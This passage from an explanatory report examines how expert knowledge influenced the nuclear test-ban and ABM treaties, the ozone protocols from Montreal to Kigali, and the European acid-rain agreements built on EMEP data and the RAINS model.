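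These interests help explain why the superpowers could accept a ban, but without the fallout evidence there would have been much less public pressure for one. In Haas's theory, experts persuade officials from inside government. Lodge's telegram suggests a different route, in which officials already knew the facts and feared what the public would do when it learned them.

### Adler's study of American arms controllers

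According to Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, the American experts who developed the theory of nuclear arms control had more direct influence on a later agreement. They believed peace was most stable when each superpower could survive a first strike and still retaliate, because neither would then gain by attacking. Missile defences could upset this balance. A country with good defences might hope to stop a weakened retaliation, and its rival would build more missiles to get through them.

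According to Adler, the experts worked out the theory in the United States, the American government chose it as the basis for negotiations, and it then spread to the Soviet Union. The Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the argument against defences when American leaders put it to him in 1967. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites. Adler also found that the American community was a collection of factions with common ground against shared rivals, so a group may not need to agree closely on everything to be influential.

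Nobody could test the theory of stable deterrence, because two nuclear-armed states had never fought a nuclear war. Scientists could measure strontium-90 in a tooth, but analysts had to work out the stability of deterrence from models. This makes the case a strong one for the influence of ideas, but it also makes Soviet motives harder to determine. Moscow may have adopted the American theory, or it may have wanted to stop an American defence system that the US Senate had narrowly approved in 1969. The treaty is consistent with either motive, and only records of how Soviet officials reasoned can distinguish them. The superpowers seem to have applied the theory selectively to their offensive weapons. Many arms controllers opposed missiles that carried several warheads, since these made a first strike more tempting, but both countries deployed them in large numbers during the 1970s.

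## How forecasts of harm changed what states wanted in the ozone treaties

The case for an ozone treaty began in 1974, when two chemists predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would thin the ozone layer over the coming decades. Governments argued about CFCs for thirteen years and signed a treaty limiting them before scientists had linked any measured ozone loss to them. By contrast, when the superpowers agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the open air, scientists had already measured strontium-90 in milk and bone.

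### How chlorine destroys ozone

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms. A thin layer of it, mostly between 15 and 30 kilometres up, absorbs the sun's ultraviolet-B radiation, which can cause skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon that manufacturers used to propel aerosols, cool refrigerators, blow foam and clean electronic parts. Manufacturers valued them because they were non-toxic and hardly reacted with anything. Because they are so unreactive, nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down.

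Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California at Irvine, worked out where the gases would end up and published the answer in *Nature* in June 1974. CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms. Two reactions follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine destroys ozone in two reactions. In the first, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, forming chlorine monoxide and ordinary oxygen. In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom, which produces another molecule of ordinary oxygen and releases the chlorine atom. The chlorine atom can then repeat the cycle, destroying tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it forms a stable compound such as hydrogen chloride.

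Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs would last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere and could reach 10 to 30 times their level at the time. They soon estimated that ozone would eventually fall by 7 to 13% if production stayed constant. Because the gases last so long, ozone would remain depleted for decades after people stopped using them, so waiting for proof risked prolonged damage. But the evidence was indirect. According to a textbook passage that Pielke quotes in *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges*, the two men combined other researchers' measurements with known chemistry and relied on no experiments or new observations of their own.

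### The science and the rules from 1978 to 1990

The first rules came quickly and covered spray cans, which seemed frivolous and had cheap substitutes. Within about a year Johnson Wax, a large American maker of spray cans, said it would give up CFCs, and Oregon banned them in aerosols. The federal government banned CFCs in all but essential sprays from October 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps. But other uses kept growing, and by 1984 American and world production of CFCs had passed their levels from before the bans.

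UNEP brought 33 countries together in Washington in 1977 to discuss the ozone layer, and formal treaty talks began in 1982. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted others to ban CFC aerosols, while the European Community preferred a cap on the capacity of factories to produce CFCs. Each side proposed a measure that would require little change from itself, since the Americans had already banned the sprays and the Europeans had plenty of idle capacity. Because of this disagreement, the Vienna Convention of March 1985 set no limits on CFCs.

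Forecasts of ozone loss also changed in these years as chemists remeasured reaction rates. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences forecast an eventual loss of about 16.5%. Its estimate fell to 5 to 9% in 1982 and 2 to 4% in 1984. A government guided only by these forecasts would have been less worried in 1984 than in 1979.

| Date | State of the science | State of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Models predict a loss of several per cent over many decades. Nobody has measured one. | The United States bans CFCs in non-essential aerosols. |
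| March 1985 | The latest forecasts are the lowest so far. | The Vienna Convention provides for research and exchange of data, with no limits on CFCs. |
| May 1985 | Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey report that ozone over their station each October has fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted it. | No change. |
| September 1987 | Scientists still disagree about what causes the Antarctic hole. | The Montreal Protocol freezes CFC use and then halves it by the end of the 1990s. |
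| March 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel, more than 100 scientists led by NASA's Robert Watson, blames human-made chlorine for the hole and finds losses of 1.7 to 3% over northern mid-latitudes since 1969. | States have signed the protocol, but it is not yet in force. |
| June 1990 | Expert panels find that chlorine will go on rising under the Montreal limits. | In London, parties agree to end the use of CFCs by 2000. |

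### What experts agreed on in September 1987

The Antarctic hole supported Molina and Rowland's theory but also posed a problem for it. The second reaction in the theory needs free oxygen atoms, which are scarce in the lower stratosphere over Antarctica in early spring, when and where the ozone was disappearing. Some chemists thought that icy clouds were turning stable chlorine compounds back into reactive ones. Others proposed that winds were bringing up air that contained little ozone, or that the sun's activity was producing nitrogen compounds that destroyed ozone.

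In August and September 1987, a NASA-led team flew research aircraft from southern Chile into the ozone hole to find out what was causing it. They found that ozone fell sharply wherever chlorine monoxide was high. Diplomats adopted the protocol in Montreal on 16 September, while the flights were still going on, and the team announced its first results two weeks later. According to Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, delegates had agreed not to discuss the hole because nobody could yet explain it.

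Researchers now agree on how the ozone hole forms, and NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, summarizes the process. A ring of wind, the polar vortex, traps very cold air over Antarctica, and clouds form in it. Chlorine and bromine react on the cloud particles and then destroy ozone when sunlight returns. In the main cycle, two chlorine monoxide molecules combine and then break up in sunlight, so the process needs no free oxygen atoms.

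By the time of Montreal, experts agreed on much of the science. An international assessment that NASA, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), UNEP and others published in 1986 found that atmospheric concentrations of the two main CFCs had almost doubled in ten years. It predicted an average ozone loss of about 9% by the second half of the twenty-first century if emissions stayed at the 1980 rate. Nobody seriously disputed that CFCs lasted for decades and carried chlorine to the stratosphere, that chlorine destroyed ozone in the laboratory, or that less ozone would let through more ultraviolet light. In April 1987 UNEP brought modellers together in Würzburg to compare their results, and all of them predicted losses if emissions kept growing. But they could not say whether the ozone layer as a whole had already begun to thin, or how large the loss would be.

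Scientists had reached only a partial consensus on the hazard, and it concerned future harm. Pielke, a political scientist, criticizes a chapter in a science manual for American judges that, by his account, describes action as following a consensus beyond reasonable question. The dates support him, at least for the aerosol ban and the Montreal Protocol, since both came before such a consensus. This does not mean science mattered little, because without the forecast no government would have had any reason to regulate a coolant that seemed harmless.

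### Ozone depletion potentials and the halving of CFCs

The protocol's parties had to limit several gases that did unequal damage. They compared the gases by ozone depletion potential, which is the ozone that a kilogram of a gas destroys over its lifetime divided by the ozone that a kilogram of CFC-11 destroys. In the protocol's annex, CFC-11 and CFC-12 have a value of 1.0, and CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning electronics, has 0.8. Halon-1301, a gas for putting out fires, has a value of 10 because it contains bromine, which destroys ozone more efficiently than chlorine. Because ozone depletion potential is a ratio, many of the errors that made forecasts of total ozone loss unreliable cancel out.

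A country's consumption of each gas is what it produces plus what it imports, minus what it exports. Suppose a country makes 10,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and exports 3,000, and also imports 2,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and 5,000 of CFC-113. Its weighted consumption is

(7,000 × 1.0) + (2,000 × 1.0) + (5,000 × 0.8) = 13,000 tonnes.

A country that uses 13,000 weighted tonnes of three CFCs and must halve that total can divide the remaining 6,500 among them. If it stops using CFC-113, it cuts its total by only 4,000 tonnes and must cut the other 2,500 from its coolants and foams. If its electronics industry matters more, it can keep using CFC-113 as a solvent and cut the other two gases further. This flexibility helped win over Japan, which used a great deal of CFC-113. Halons were in a separate group with its own limit, so no country could make a small cut in halons to allow a large increase in CFCs.

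The 50% cut was a bargain between the United States and the European Community, not a figure derived from chemistry. In late 1986 the United States proposed a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95%, while the Community would accept a freeze and perhaps a cut of 20%. Developing countries with very low CFC use got ten more years to comply, and parties agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed on the first day.

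### The American cost-benefit estimate

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) expressed the forecast harm in deaths and then in dollars. In 1987 it estimated that uncontrolled growth in CFCs could cause more than three million extra deaths from skin cancer among Americans then alive or born before 2075. It then compared the value to the United States of joining the protocol with the value of making the same cuts alone. The cuts would cost the country about $21 billion in 1985 dollars either way, but it would gain about $1,363 billion by acting alone and about $3,575 billion if the other parties also made the cuts.

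On these figures, the benefits to the United States were about 65 times the costs if it acted alone and 170 times under the protocol. It had no reason to wait for other countries, but their participation was worth another $2,212 billion. The estimates depend on long-range forecasts of ozone loss, the value placed on each life saved and the discount applied to deaths a century away, all of which an economist could dispute. But even if the EPA had overstated the benefits of acting alone sixtyfold, they would still have covered the costs.

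The EPA published its full analysis after the signing, so those figures cannot have decided the American position. An earlier study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers may have done so. The Reagan administration was hostile to new regulation, and in the spring of 1987 some of its members wanted to reopen the American offer. The interior secretary, Donald Hodel, reportedly favoured hats and sunglasses instead. The council found that the benefits of controls far exceeded the costs even on cautious assumptions, and in June the president approved a negotiating position that still called for large cuts. The forecast of harm seems to have changed, or at least preserved, what the government wanted.

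### DuPont's change of position

DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop making them if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. For the next decade it maintained that no such evidence existed, and NJIT's *Stratospheric Ozone Layer Depletion* describes it as refusing to admit a problem. It shelved most of its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely.

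In September 1986, as talks on a protocol were about to start, DuPont came out in favour of international limits on CFCs. By then, an environmental group's lawsuit had put the EPA on a timetable to decide on new American rules, and DuPont had good reason to prefer limits that also bound its foreign competitors. As late as 4 March 1988, its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. The Ozone Trends Panel reported on 15 March, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

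DuPont decided to give up CFCs nine days after scientists reported measured ozone losses and a cause. It had read the earlier forecasts for fourteen years without doing so, and the timing is about the best evidence of scientific persuasion in this case. But the Montreal Protocol already required DuPont's American market to be halved, CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it had restarted its work on substitutes in 1986, so giving up CFCs was cheaper for the company in 1988 than it would have been in 1978.

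Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that regime scholars tend to see companies as merely adapting to standards that states set. He accepts that this is partly true, but ozone depletion lent itself to a technical solution more than most environmental problems, and that gave the firms with the technology a central role. DuPont's change of position in 1988 came too late to explain the Montreal text. It matters much more for London, where ministers could promise to abolish CFCs knowing that the largest producer had said it could be done.

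### Haas's experts and Litfin's brokers

Haas counted ozone as one of his best cases. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) he argued that a transnational community of atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers gathered evidence, presented it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies. The community's methods ranged from persuading individuals to taking over decision-making channels. Its members and allies in the EPA and the State Department pushed the American government towards strict controls, and UNEP, under its director Mostafa Tolba, a microbiologist, did the same with other governments. Once the United States and DuPont had moved, the world market changed for other governments and firms, regardless of their views on the chemistry.

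*The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart based on Haas's work, includes Molina, Rowland, Farman, Watson and the chemist Paul Crutzen, but also two diplomats, Benedick and his superior at the State Department, John Negroponte. If the officials who made the policy were members, it is hard to say that the community persuaded the government, since part of the government was in it by definition. The two diplomats also lack the recognised scientific expertise that Haas's definition seems to require.

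In *Ozone Discourses* (1994), Karen Litfin thought the scientists influenced the outcome less than the people who interpreted their findings. India Environment Portal's review, *Science backs the politically correct*, summarizes her starting point as the power of competing bodies of knowledge, with knowledge and power each shaping the other. On her account, few scientists told governments what to do, and the forecasts could support several policies. Knowledge brokers, mostly officials who could read the research and explain it in terms politicians could use, chose which facts to present.

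Her best example is chlorine loading. Models of future ozone loss gave modest and shifting results, and under some of them a freeze on CFCs looked adequate. Analysts at the EPA instead asked how far emissions would have to fall for chlorine to stop building up. A gas stops accumulating when people release no more of it each year than sunlight destroys. In the mid-1980s sunlight was destroying only about 15% of annual emissions, so emissions had to fall by roughly 85%. This calculation required no ozone model or new discovery, but it meant that the same research now supported a much stricter remedy.

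Litfin also argues that the Antarctic hole strengthened the case for precaution. Delegates had formally set the hole aside, but they all knew about it, and in her view it made sudden, unforeseen damage believable. Cutting emissions before there was proof then came to seem sensible. The protocol's preamble fits this argument. In the text reproduced in *Ozone Layer Protection*, the parties say they are determined to take "precautionary measures" against emissions.

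Litfin's account explains the timing better up to 1987. Forecasts of ozone loss were lower in 1984 than in 1979, and governments became willing to act only after Farman's paper, when experts had a striking observation but did not agree on its cause. Haas's account does better from March 1988, because scientists had then reached a real consensus on the cause and policy changed soon afterwards. Neither account explains Britain's position very well. British scientists had found the hole, and the British government received the same assessments as the American government, yet Britain led the resistance to deep cuts until 1988. Its largest chemical company, ICI, was a major exporter of CFCs, and an explanation based on economic interest fits Britain's resistance better than one based on ideas.

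### How the assessment panels tightened the limits

Two clauses in the protocol made later cuts much easier to adopt than the first. Parties have to review the controls at least every four years, using reports from panels of experts. They can then vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on any gas already listed. Originally, that majority also had to account for at least half of total consumption. The change binds all parties after six months, including those who voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. Adding a new gas, however, takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

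In 1989 the first scientific panel concluded that chlorine would keep rising even if every country obeyed the Montreal limits, and that the Antarctic hole would last until chlorine fell back to about two parts per billion, its level in the 1970s. The technology panel, whose members included engineers from the industries that used CFCs, judged that the world could cut the main CFCs by at least 95% by 2000. In London in June 1990, parties agreed to phase out CFCs and halons by 2000. They also put two solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, under control and set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the changes, which brought China and India into the treaty.

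The Ozone Trends Panel and DuPont probably did more than the new panels to settle the goal of ending CFCs. The European Community had accepted that goal in March 1989, and in Helsinki that May some eighty governments endorsed a phase-out by 2000, before the new panels had finished their reports. The new panels had the most influence on the list of gases, since few politicians had been thinking about solvents. The effect of the 1991 assessment is clearer. It reported losses outside the polar regions in spring and summer, when people are outdoors, and in Copenhagen in 1992 parties brought the end of CFCs in rich countries forward to 1996.

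The routine has hardly changed since. Hundreds of scientists draft and review each assessment, and according to NOAA's timetable for the 2026 report, authors could cite only papers that journals had accepted by 1 June. Governments have also used the protocol to limit gases that do not harm ozone. Under the Kigali Amendment of 2016, they are cutting hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and are powerful greenhouse gases.

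Governments do not always follow expert advice. Parties met again in Kigali in November 2026 to decide how much to give developing countries for 2027 to 2029. The technology panel had estimated the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported. According to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat, governments settled on $695 million, a little over half of the panel's lowest figure, and $335 million of that was left over from earlier funding. The panels also told the meeting that the atmosphere contains more HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, than countries' reports can account for. Parties encouraged governments to share their data voluntarily and asked the scientists for more analysis, but set no new limit.

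### The state of the ozone layer

The last full assessment, from 2022, projected that if countries keep to current policies, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives these dates and reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way from their peak around 2000 to their level before the ozone hole. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* gives the end of 2026 as the due date for the next full assessment.

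The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the long-term trend, because weather changes it so much. The 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades. At its worst it was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010 (WMO, 2026). A year later an unusually strong polar vortex produced the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of records, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres. A senior scientist who worked on the measurements told NOAA that this hole could have been up to about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the air had held as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000.

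The Ozone Secretariat calculates that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, but that figure excludes gases used as feedstock, the raw material for making other chemicals. Factories may still use the gases this way because experts assumed that only about 0.5% would leak and that this use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that both assumptions were wrong. Feedstock use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% now escapes, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). At current rates, the leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

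## How a shared model set national targets for acid rain in Europe

A tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it is released, so the ozone treaties could give all rich countries the same timetable. The damage from a tonne of sulphur depends on where it lands. Sulphur from a British power station may fall on a Norwegian lake, on limestone that neutralises it, or into the sea. European governments first agreed to cut each country's sulphur emissions by the same percentage. Nine years later they agreed on a different target for each country, based largely on a computer model.

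### How sulphur and nitrogen reach a distant lake

Power stations and metal smelters emit sulphur dioxide, and vehicles and power stations emit nitrogen oxides. In the air these gases turn into sulphuric and nitric acid. Rain in clean air has a pH of about 5.6, while polluted rain is typically between 3.5 and 5.0. Rain that is one point lower on this scale is ten times as acidic. Ammonia from manure and fertiliser makes rain less acidic but can acidify the soil after it lands.

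*Acid rain in Europe and the United States* (Menz and Seip, 2004) explains why the same rain kills the fish in one lake and not in another. Most of the water in a lake first fell on the land around it and drained through the soil. Sulphate from acid rain washes out of the soil, and because it is negatively charged, it takes positively charged particles with it. In soil rich in calcium and magnesium, it takes mostly those, and the lake stays fairly healthy while the soil slowly loses its ability to neutralise acid. In soil that is already acidic, it takes aluminium and hydrogen instead, and dissolved aluminium is toxic to fish.

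Thin soils on granite, common in Scandinavia, can neutralise little acid. Older soils further south hold on to sulphate, so the water there may not change for decades. Prevailing winds carry pollution north-east. Many plants built taller chimneys, which improved the air in nearby towns but sent the gases further. From about 1950 Norway lost fish from thousands of lakes, partly because of coal burned in other countries.

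### From Odén's article to the OECD study

The English chemist Robert Angus Smith described acid rain around Manchester in 1852, but hardly anyone followed up his work. In the 1960s, the Swedish scientist Svante Odén found that both rain and surface water were becoming more acid as Europe's sulphur emissions grew. He used records from a European network that had measured the chemistry of rain since 1954 and from a network he had set up in 1961 for Scandinavian lakes and rivers. He published the finding in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* in October 1967, under a headline about "insidious chemical warfare" among European nations.

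Within weeks the Swedish government raised the issue at the OECD, the organisation of Western industrial countries. Other delegates thought sulphur dioxide was a local problem that tall chimneys would solve. *Acid Rain* (2018), IVL Swedish Environmental Research Institute's report on a symposium of people who took part, describes how the Swedish delegate Göran Persson changed their minds by pointing out that radioactivity from Chinese bomb tests had travelled between continents. The meeting agreed that sulphur might travel too.

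Eleven countries joined an OECD study that combined emission inventories, air and rain measurements and models of how the wind carried pollutants. In 1977 the OECD concluded that sulphur compounds "do travel long distances" and that emissions from other countries measurably affected the air in every European country. According to *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd et al., 2019), some doubts remained about the amounts.

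Scientists took longer to agree on the harm. Norway began a large research programme on forests and fish in 1972, and foreign governments and professors in Oslo strongly criticised its first results in 1976. By 1980 the programme had concluded that sulphur from far away was acidifying lakes and killing trout and salmon. It found no significant evidence of damage to Norwegian forests.

### The 1979 convention and EMEP

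Thirty-two countries and the European Community signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution in Geneva in November 1979. They agreed to "endeavour to limit" air pollution and, as far as possible, gradually reduce it, using the best technology that was economically feasible. The convention set no limit for any pollutant and no deadline.

Most of the countries that would have had to pay for cuts were not the ones losing fish. Britain exported far more sulphur than it received, and West Germany also resisted firm duties at this stage. In 1977 the journal *Nature* put the cost of Norway's fish losses at about $1 million and suggested that Britain send limestone to add to the lakes. Menz and Seip presume that the figure covered only the commercial value of the fish. The talks had also grown out of the thaw between East and West, in which the environment was one subject the two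 blocs could discuss. Governments that mainly wanted contact across the Iron Curtain had little reason to insist on strict terms.

The convention took over a monitoring programme, known as EMEP, that had begun in 1977. By the mid-1990s it had about 100 sampling stations in 33 countries, two centres in Oslo and one in Moscow. Its modellers start with each country's emissions, calculate where the wind and rain take them, and check the results against measurements. For each pollutant they produce a table that scientists called a "blame matrix", with the emitting countries along one side and the receiving countries along the other. An official in Oslo could look up how much of Norway's sulphur came from Britain, from East Germany and from Norway itself.

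EMEP's tables rely partly on emission figures that governments report themselves, and coverage of southern Europe was thin. The tables also more or less assume that halving a country's emissions would halve the deposition it caused elsewhere, which scientists debated in the early 1980s. Menz and Seip judge that departures from this rule are too small to matter for policy. Their evidence includes a site in southernmost Norway, where sulphur deposition fell by half between 1976–85 and 1995–2001, after large cuts in European emissions. EMEP was cheap, with a budget of about $1.9 million in 1995, and all parties share the cost under a separate 1984 protocol.

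### West Germany and the dying forests

In 1980 the German scientist Bernhard Ulrich warned that sulphur deposition was releasing aluminium in forest soils and seriously threatened Europe's trees. In November 1981 the magazine *Der Spiegel* put a dying forest on its cover. The West German government proposed a new rule for large power stations in late 1981 and made it much stricter before adopting it in 1983. At a 1982 conference in Stockholm, West Germany, which had been reluctant until then, argued strongly for controls on sulphur dioxide.

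Official surveys seemed to confirm the danger to forests. *Acid Lessons?* (Wettestad 1996) reports that the estimated share of damaged forest rose from 8% in 1982 to 34% in 1983 and about 50% in 1984. Most of this damage was slight, and the share of forest with moderate or serious damage peaked at 19% in 1985. According to one study Wettestad cites, German scientists knew that the early surveys were not scientifically valid, because they listed poorly understood symptoms imprecisely. The scientists still supported the new controls as a precaution.

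The predicted widespread death of forests did not happen. Menz and Seip write that sulphur dioxide probably damaged trees directly in parts of Eastern Europe, and that acid rain made red spruce in North America less able to withstand cold. But they found no clear long-term trend across Europe that could be linked to acid rain, and they write that, in hindsight, the evidence behind the forecasts was "rather shaky". Drought, frost and pests also damage trees, and the surveys could not separate their effects from those of pollution.

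The best-supported finding, that British and continental sulphur was killing fish in Scandinavia, had very little effect on West Germany's position. West Germany changed its position over a much weaker claim about its own trees. Forest covered about a third of the country, the new Green party was taking votes from the other parties, and the electricity companies had money to spend. By one estimate, cleaning up the power stations cost 21 billion marks. West Germany then had an economic reason to want the same rules for its neighbours, whose industries would otherwise have lower costs. It also had an environmental reason, because about half of its air pollution came from abroad.

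### The flat 30% cut of 1985

Countries that wanted action formed a group, often called the 30% Club, and twenty-one of them signed a protocol in Helsinki in July 1985. Each had to cut its sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing its borders, by at least 30% from the 1980 level by 1993. The figure was a political compromise, set without regard to where a country's sulphur fell, how sensitive the soil was there, or what the cut would cost.

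Britain, Poland and Spain, which together produced about 23% of Europe's sulphur emissions in 1980, refused to sign. The target was easy for several of the countries that signed. West Germany had probably met or nearly met it in the year it signed, because of its own rule for power stations.

Britain moved later, and scientific agreement seems to have been only part of the reason. From 1983 the Royal Society ran a joint study of acidified lakes with the Swedish and Norwegian academies, and Britain's electricity and coal industries paid for it. Its conclusions were close to those of the Norwegian programme. At a dinner marking the end of the project, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher promised to meet Britain's commitments on acid emissions. But Britain had already made those commitments in 1988 by accepting a European Community directive on large power plants, after pressure from West Germany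 in particular.

### Critical loads

In 1988 the convention's Executive Body, in which all the parties meet, decided to base the next round of talks on critical loads. A critical load is the highest deposition of a pollutant that will not cause chemical changes leading to long-term harm to an ecosystem. In 1982 Swedish authorities had estimated that a limit of about 0.5 grams of sulphur per square metre per year would avoid large-scale damage, but that the most sensitive lakes could take no more than 0.3 grams.

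Scientists use chemical indicators of harm because they cannot count the fish or healthy trees everywhere. For lakes they use the water's capacity to neutralise acid, and for forests the ratio of aluminium to calcium in soil water, on the assumption that aluminium damages roots. Each country mapped its own critical loads, following manuals that the Netherlands prepared. Comparing these maps with EMEP's figures shows where deposition is too high and which countries' sulphur is responsible.

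### How the RAINS model worked

The RAINS (Regional Acidification Information and Simulation) model combined this information. It came from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute near Vienna funded by both East and West. Hordijk and Amann, who had both led the work on RAINS, describe how it worked in *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems* (2007).

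The model starts with forecasts of each country's energy use, industry and transport, and calculates the emissions they would produce under current rules. It also lists ways to cut those emissions, such as low-sulphur coal or equipment that cleans chimney gases, and what each would cost in each country. It then uses the transport tables to convert emissions into deposition across Europe and compares the result with the critical loads. Users can enter a plan for cuts and see what it would cost and protect, or enter a limit on deposition and find the cheapest set of cuts that meets it.

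The second use can be written in three lines. If E is a country's emissions and t is the deposition that each tonne from that country causes in a given area, then:

deposition in the area = sum over all countries of (t × E)

deposition in the area ≤ target for the area

total cost of all countries' cuts = as low as possible

Countries could not bring deposition below the critical load everywhere, because even the best available technology in every country would have left about 3% of ecosystems unprotected. Negotiators therefore considered closing a fixed share of the gap between deposition and the critical load, and one leading proposal was to close 60% of it.

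Suppose a lake district receives 1.5 grams of sulphur per square metre per year and has a critical load of 0.5 grams. Closing 60% of the 1.0 gram gap means cutting deposition by 0.6 grams, to 0.9. If the critical load were 0.3 grams, the gap would be 1.2 grams and the target 0.78. Suppose also that the sulphur comes from countries A, B and C, that the lakes are in C, and that A can cut its emissions by at most a million tonnes.

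| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions (thousand tonnes a year) | 1,400 | 500 | 300 |
| Deposition it causes in the lake district (grams) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Cost of cutting 100,000 tonnes | $50 million | $200 million | $250 million |
| Deposition avoided by that cut (grams) | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cost of avoiding 0.1 grams | $100 million | $200 million | $250 million |

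In the cheapest plan, country A cuts a million tonnes, which avoids 0.5 grams and costs $500 million. Country B then cuts 100,000 tonnes, which avoids the last 0.1 grams and costs $200 million, for a total of $700 million. A 40% cut in all three countries would also avoid 0.6 grams, but it would cost $980 million. The real model had to meet targets for many areas at once, and each further cut in a country usually cost more than the one before.

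The cheapest plan is also very unequal. Country A cuts its emissions by 71% and pays most of the cost, while country C pays nothing and gets cleaner lakes. The lake district still receives 0.9 grams, almost twice what it can tolerate.

### The Oslo protocol of 1994

Negotiators started with the idea of a flat 60% cut in every country. In 1992 they asked IIASA to compare different plans. Tuinstra, Hordijk and Amann published the main results in 1999, and teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare reproduce them.

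| Plan | Cut in emissions from 1980 | Cost a year (billion marks) | Share of ecosystem area protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries' existing plans | 29% | 15 | 78% |
| Flat 60% cut | 58% | 34 | 86% |
| Closing 60% of the gap | 59% | 26 | 93% |
| Protocol as signed | 53% | 29 | 90% |
| Best available technology everywhere | 83% | 82 | 97% |

The flat cut and the gap-closing plan removed almost the same amount of sulphur, but the gap-closing plan cost 8 billion marks a year less and protected more land, because it made the cuts where they were cheap and where the sulphur did the most harm.

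Governments signed the new protocol in Oslo in June 1994, with a different target for each country. Hordijk and Amann write that the gap-closing plan became its basis "with minor alterations", but the protocol as signed cost 3 billion marks a year more than the plan and protected three percentage points less of the ecosystem area. The model gave governments a common starting point, but they still bargained. Even strict targets left some areas at risk. Britain accepted a cut of 80% by 2010, and Wettestad notes that its emissions would then still be about 50% above the level needed to meet critical loads.

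### Why negotiators trusted the model

Governments supplied much of the data, and IIASA's staff went through the figures with each country. The modellers came from many countries, so nobody could easily dismiss the results as Swedish or Russian. Negotiators could also compare RAINS with two other models, and the work took place inside the convention, where scientists and officials met for years. Most of these explanations come from people who built the model or worked with it, but they fit the fact that governments let the model guide a treaty that would cost them billions.

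Governments had considered cost-benefit analysis and dropped it. The Soviet Union objected on principle to valuing nature at market prices, and scientists could not say reliably how much damage a given amount of acid did. Critical loads seemed to avoid both problems, but *Separating analysis from politics* (1999) argues that they contained many of the same uncertainties and political decisions. Policymakers, it argues, saw critical loads as less value-laden and overlooked the politics because they wanted to act quickly.

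A model that minimizes the total cost of emission cuts gives smaller targets to countries where cuts are expensive, so governments had a reason to report high costs. IIASA's reviews could catch some inflated figures, but an outsider could not detect them from the final map of targets.

The choice to close 60% of the gap rather than 50% or 80% was a judgement about how much damage to accept and how much to spend, although it looked like a technical setting. No scientific finding shows which percentage is right. The critical loads were also uncertain. Menz and Seip consider the assumption about aluminium and tree roots dubious and the values for forests very uncertain. Countries kept changing their maps, and in one report IIASA warned that all its results were only illustrative because five countries were about to revise their data. The model calculated the lowest total cost but did not determine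 who should pay it, and the convention had no fund to compensate a country in country A's position.

### How much of the fall the treaties caused

Europe's sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen by 80% or more since peaking around 1980 to 1990. The treaties are only part of the reason. Wettestad studied Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands and Norway, and concluded that neither the convention nor the 1985 protocol seemed to explain much of the cuts up to the early 1990s.

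By 1993 the countries in the 1985 protocol had together cut their emissions by about 48%, far more than they had promised. West Germany made its cuts under a law it passed out of concern for its forests. In Eastern Europe, emissions fell substantially only after the communist governments and much of their heavy industry collapsed around 1990. Britain never signed but still cut its emissions by 37%, mostly because of a recession and a move away from coal.

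Some evidence suggests that the 1985 sulphur protocol made a difference. By 1989 the countries that had signed it were doing markedly better on average than those that had not, although governments that already planned to cut emissions were also the most likely to sign. Political scientists can predict negotiating positions fairly well from how vulnerable states were and how much cuts would cost them, without reference to the treaty. But Marc Levy, whose study Wettestad draws on, thought it highly unlikely that Britain would have adopted its sulphur measures without the protocol, because the protocol changed the debate there.

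The 1994 protocol called for a 53% cut, compared with the 29% countries had planned. But the 1985 signatories had already made cuts not far short of 53% by 1993, so the existing plans were probably a poor guide to what would have happened without the protocol. This comparison is rough because the two groups of countries were not identical. The model most clearly affected how the cuts were divided between countries, and it is much harder to show how much it increased the total.

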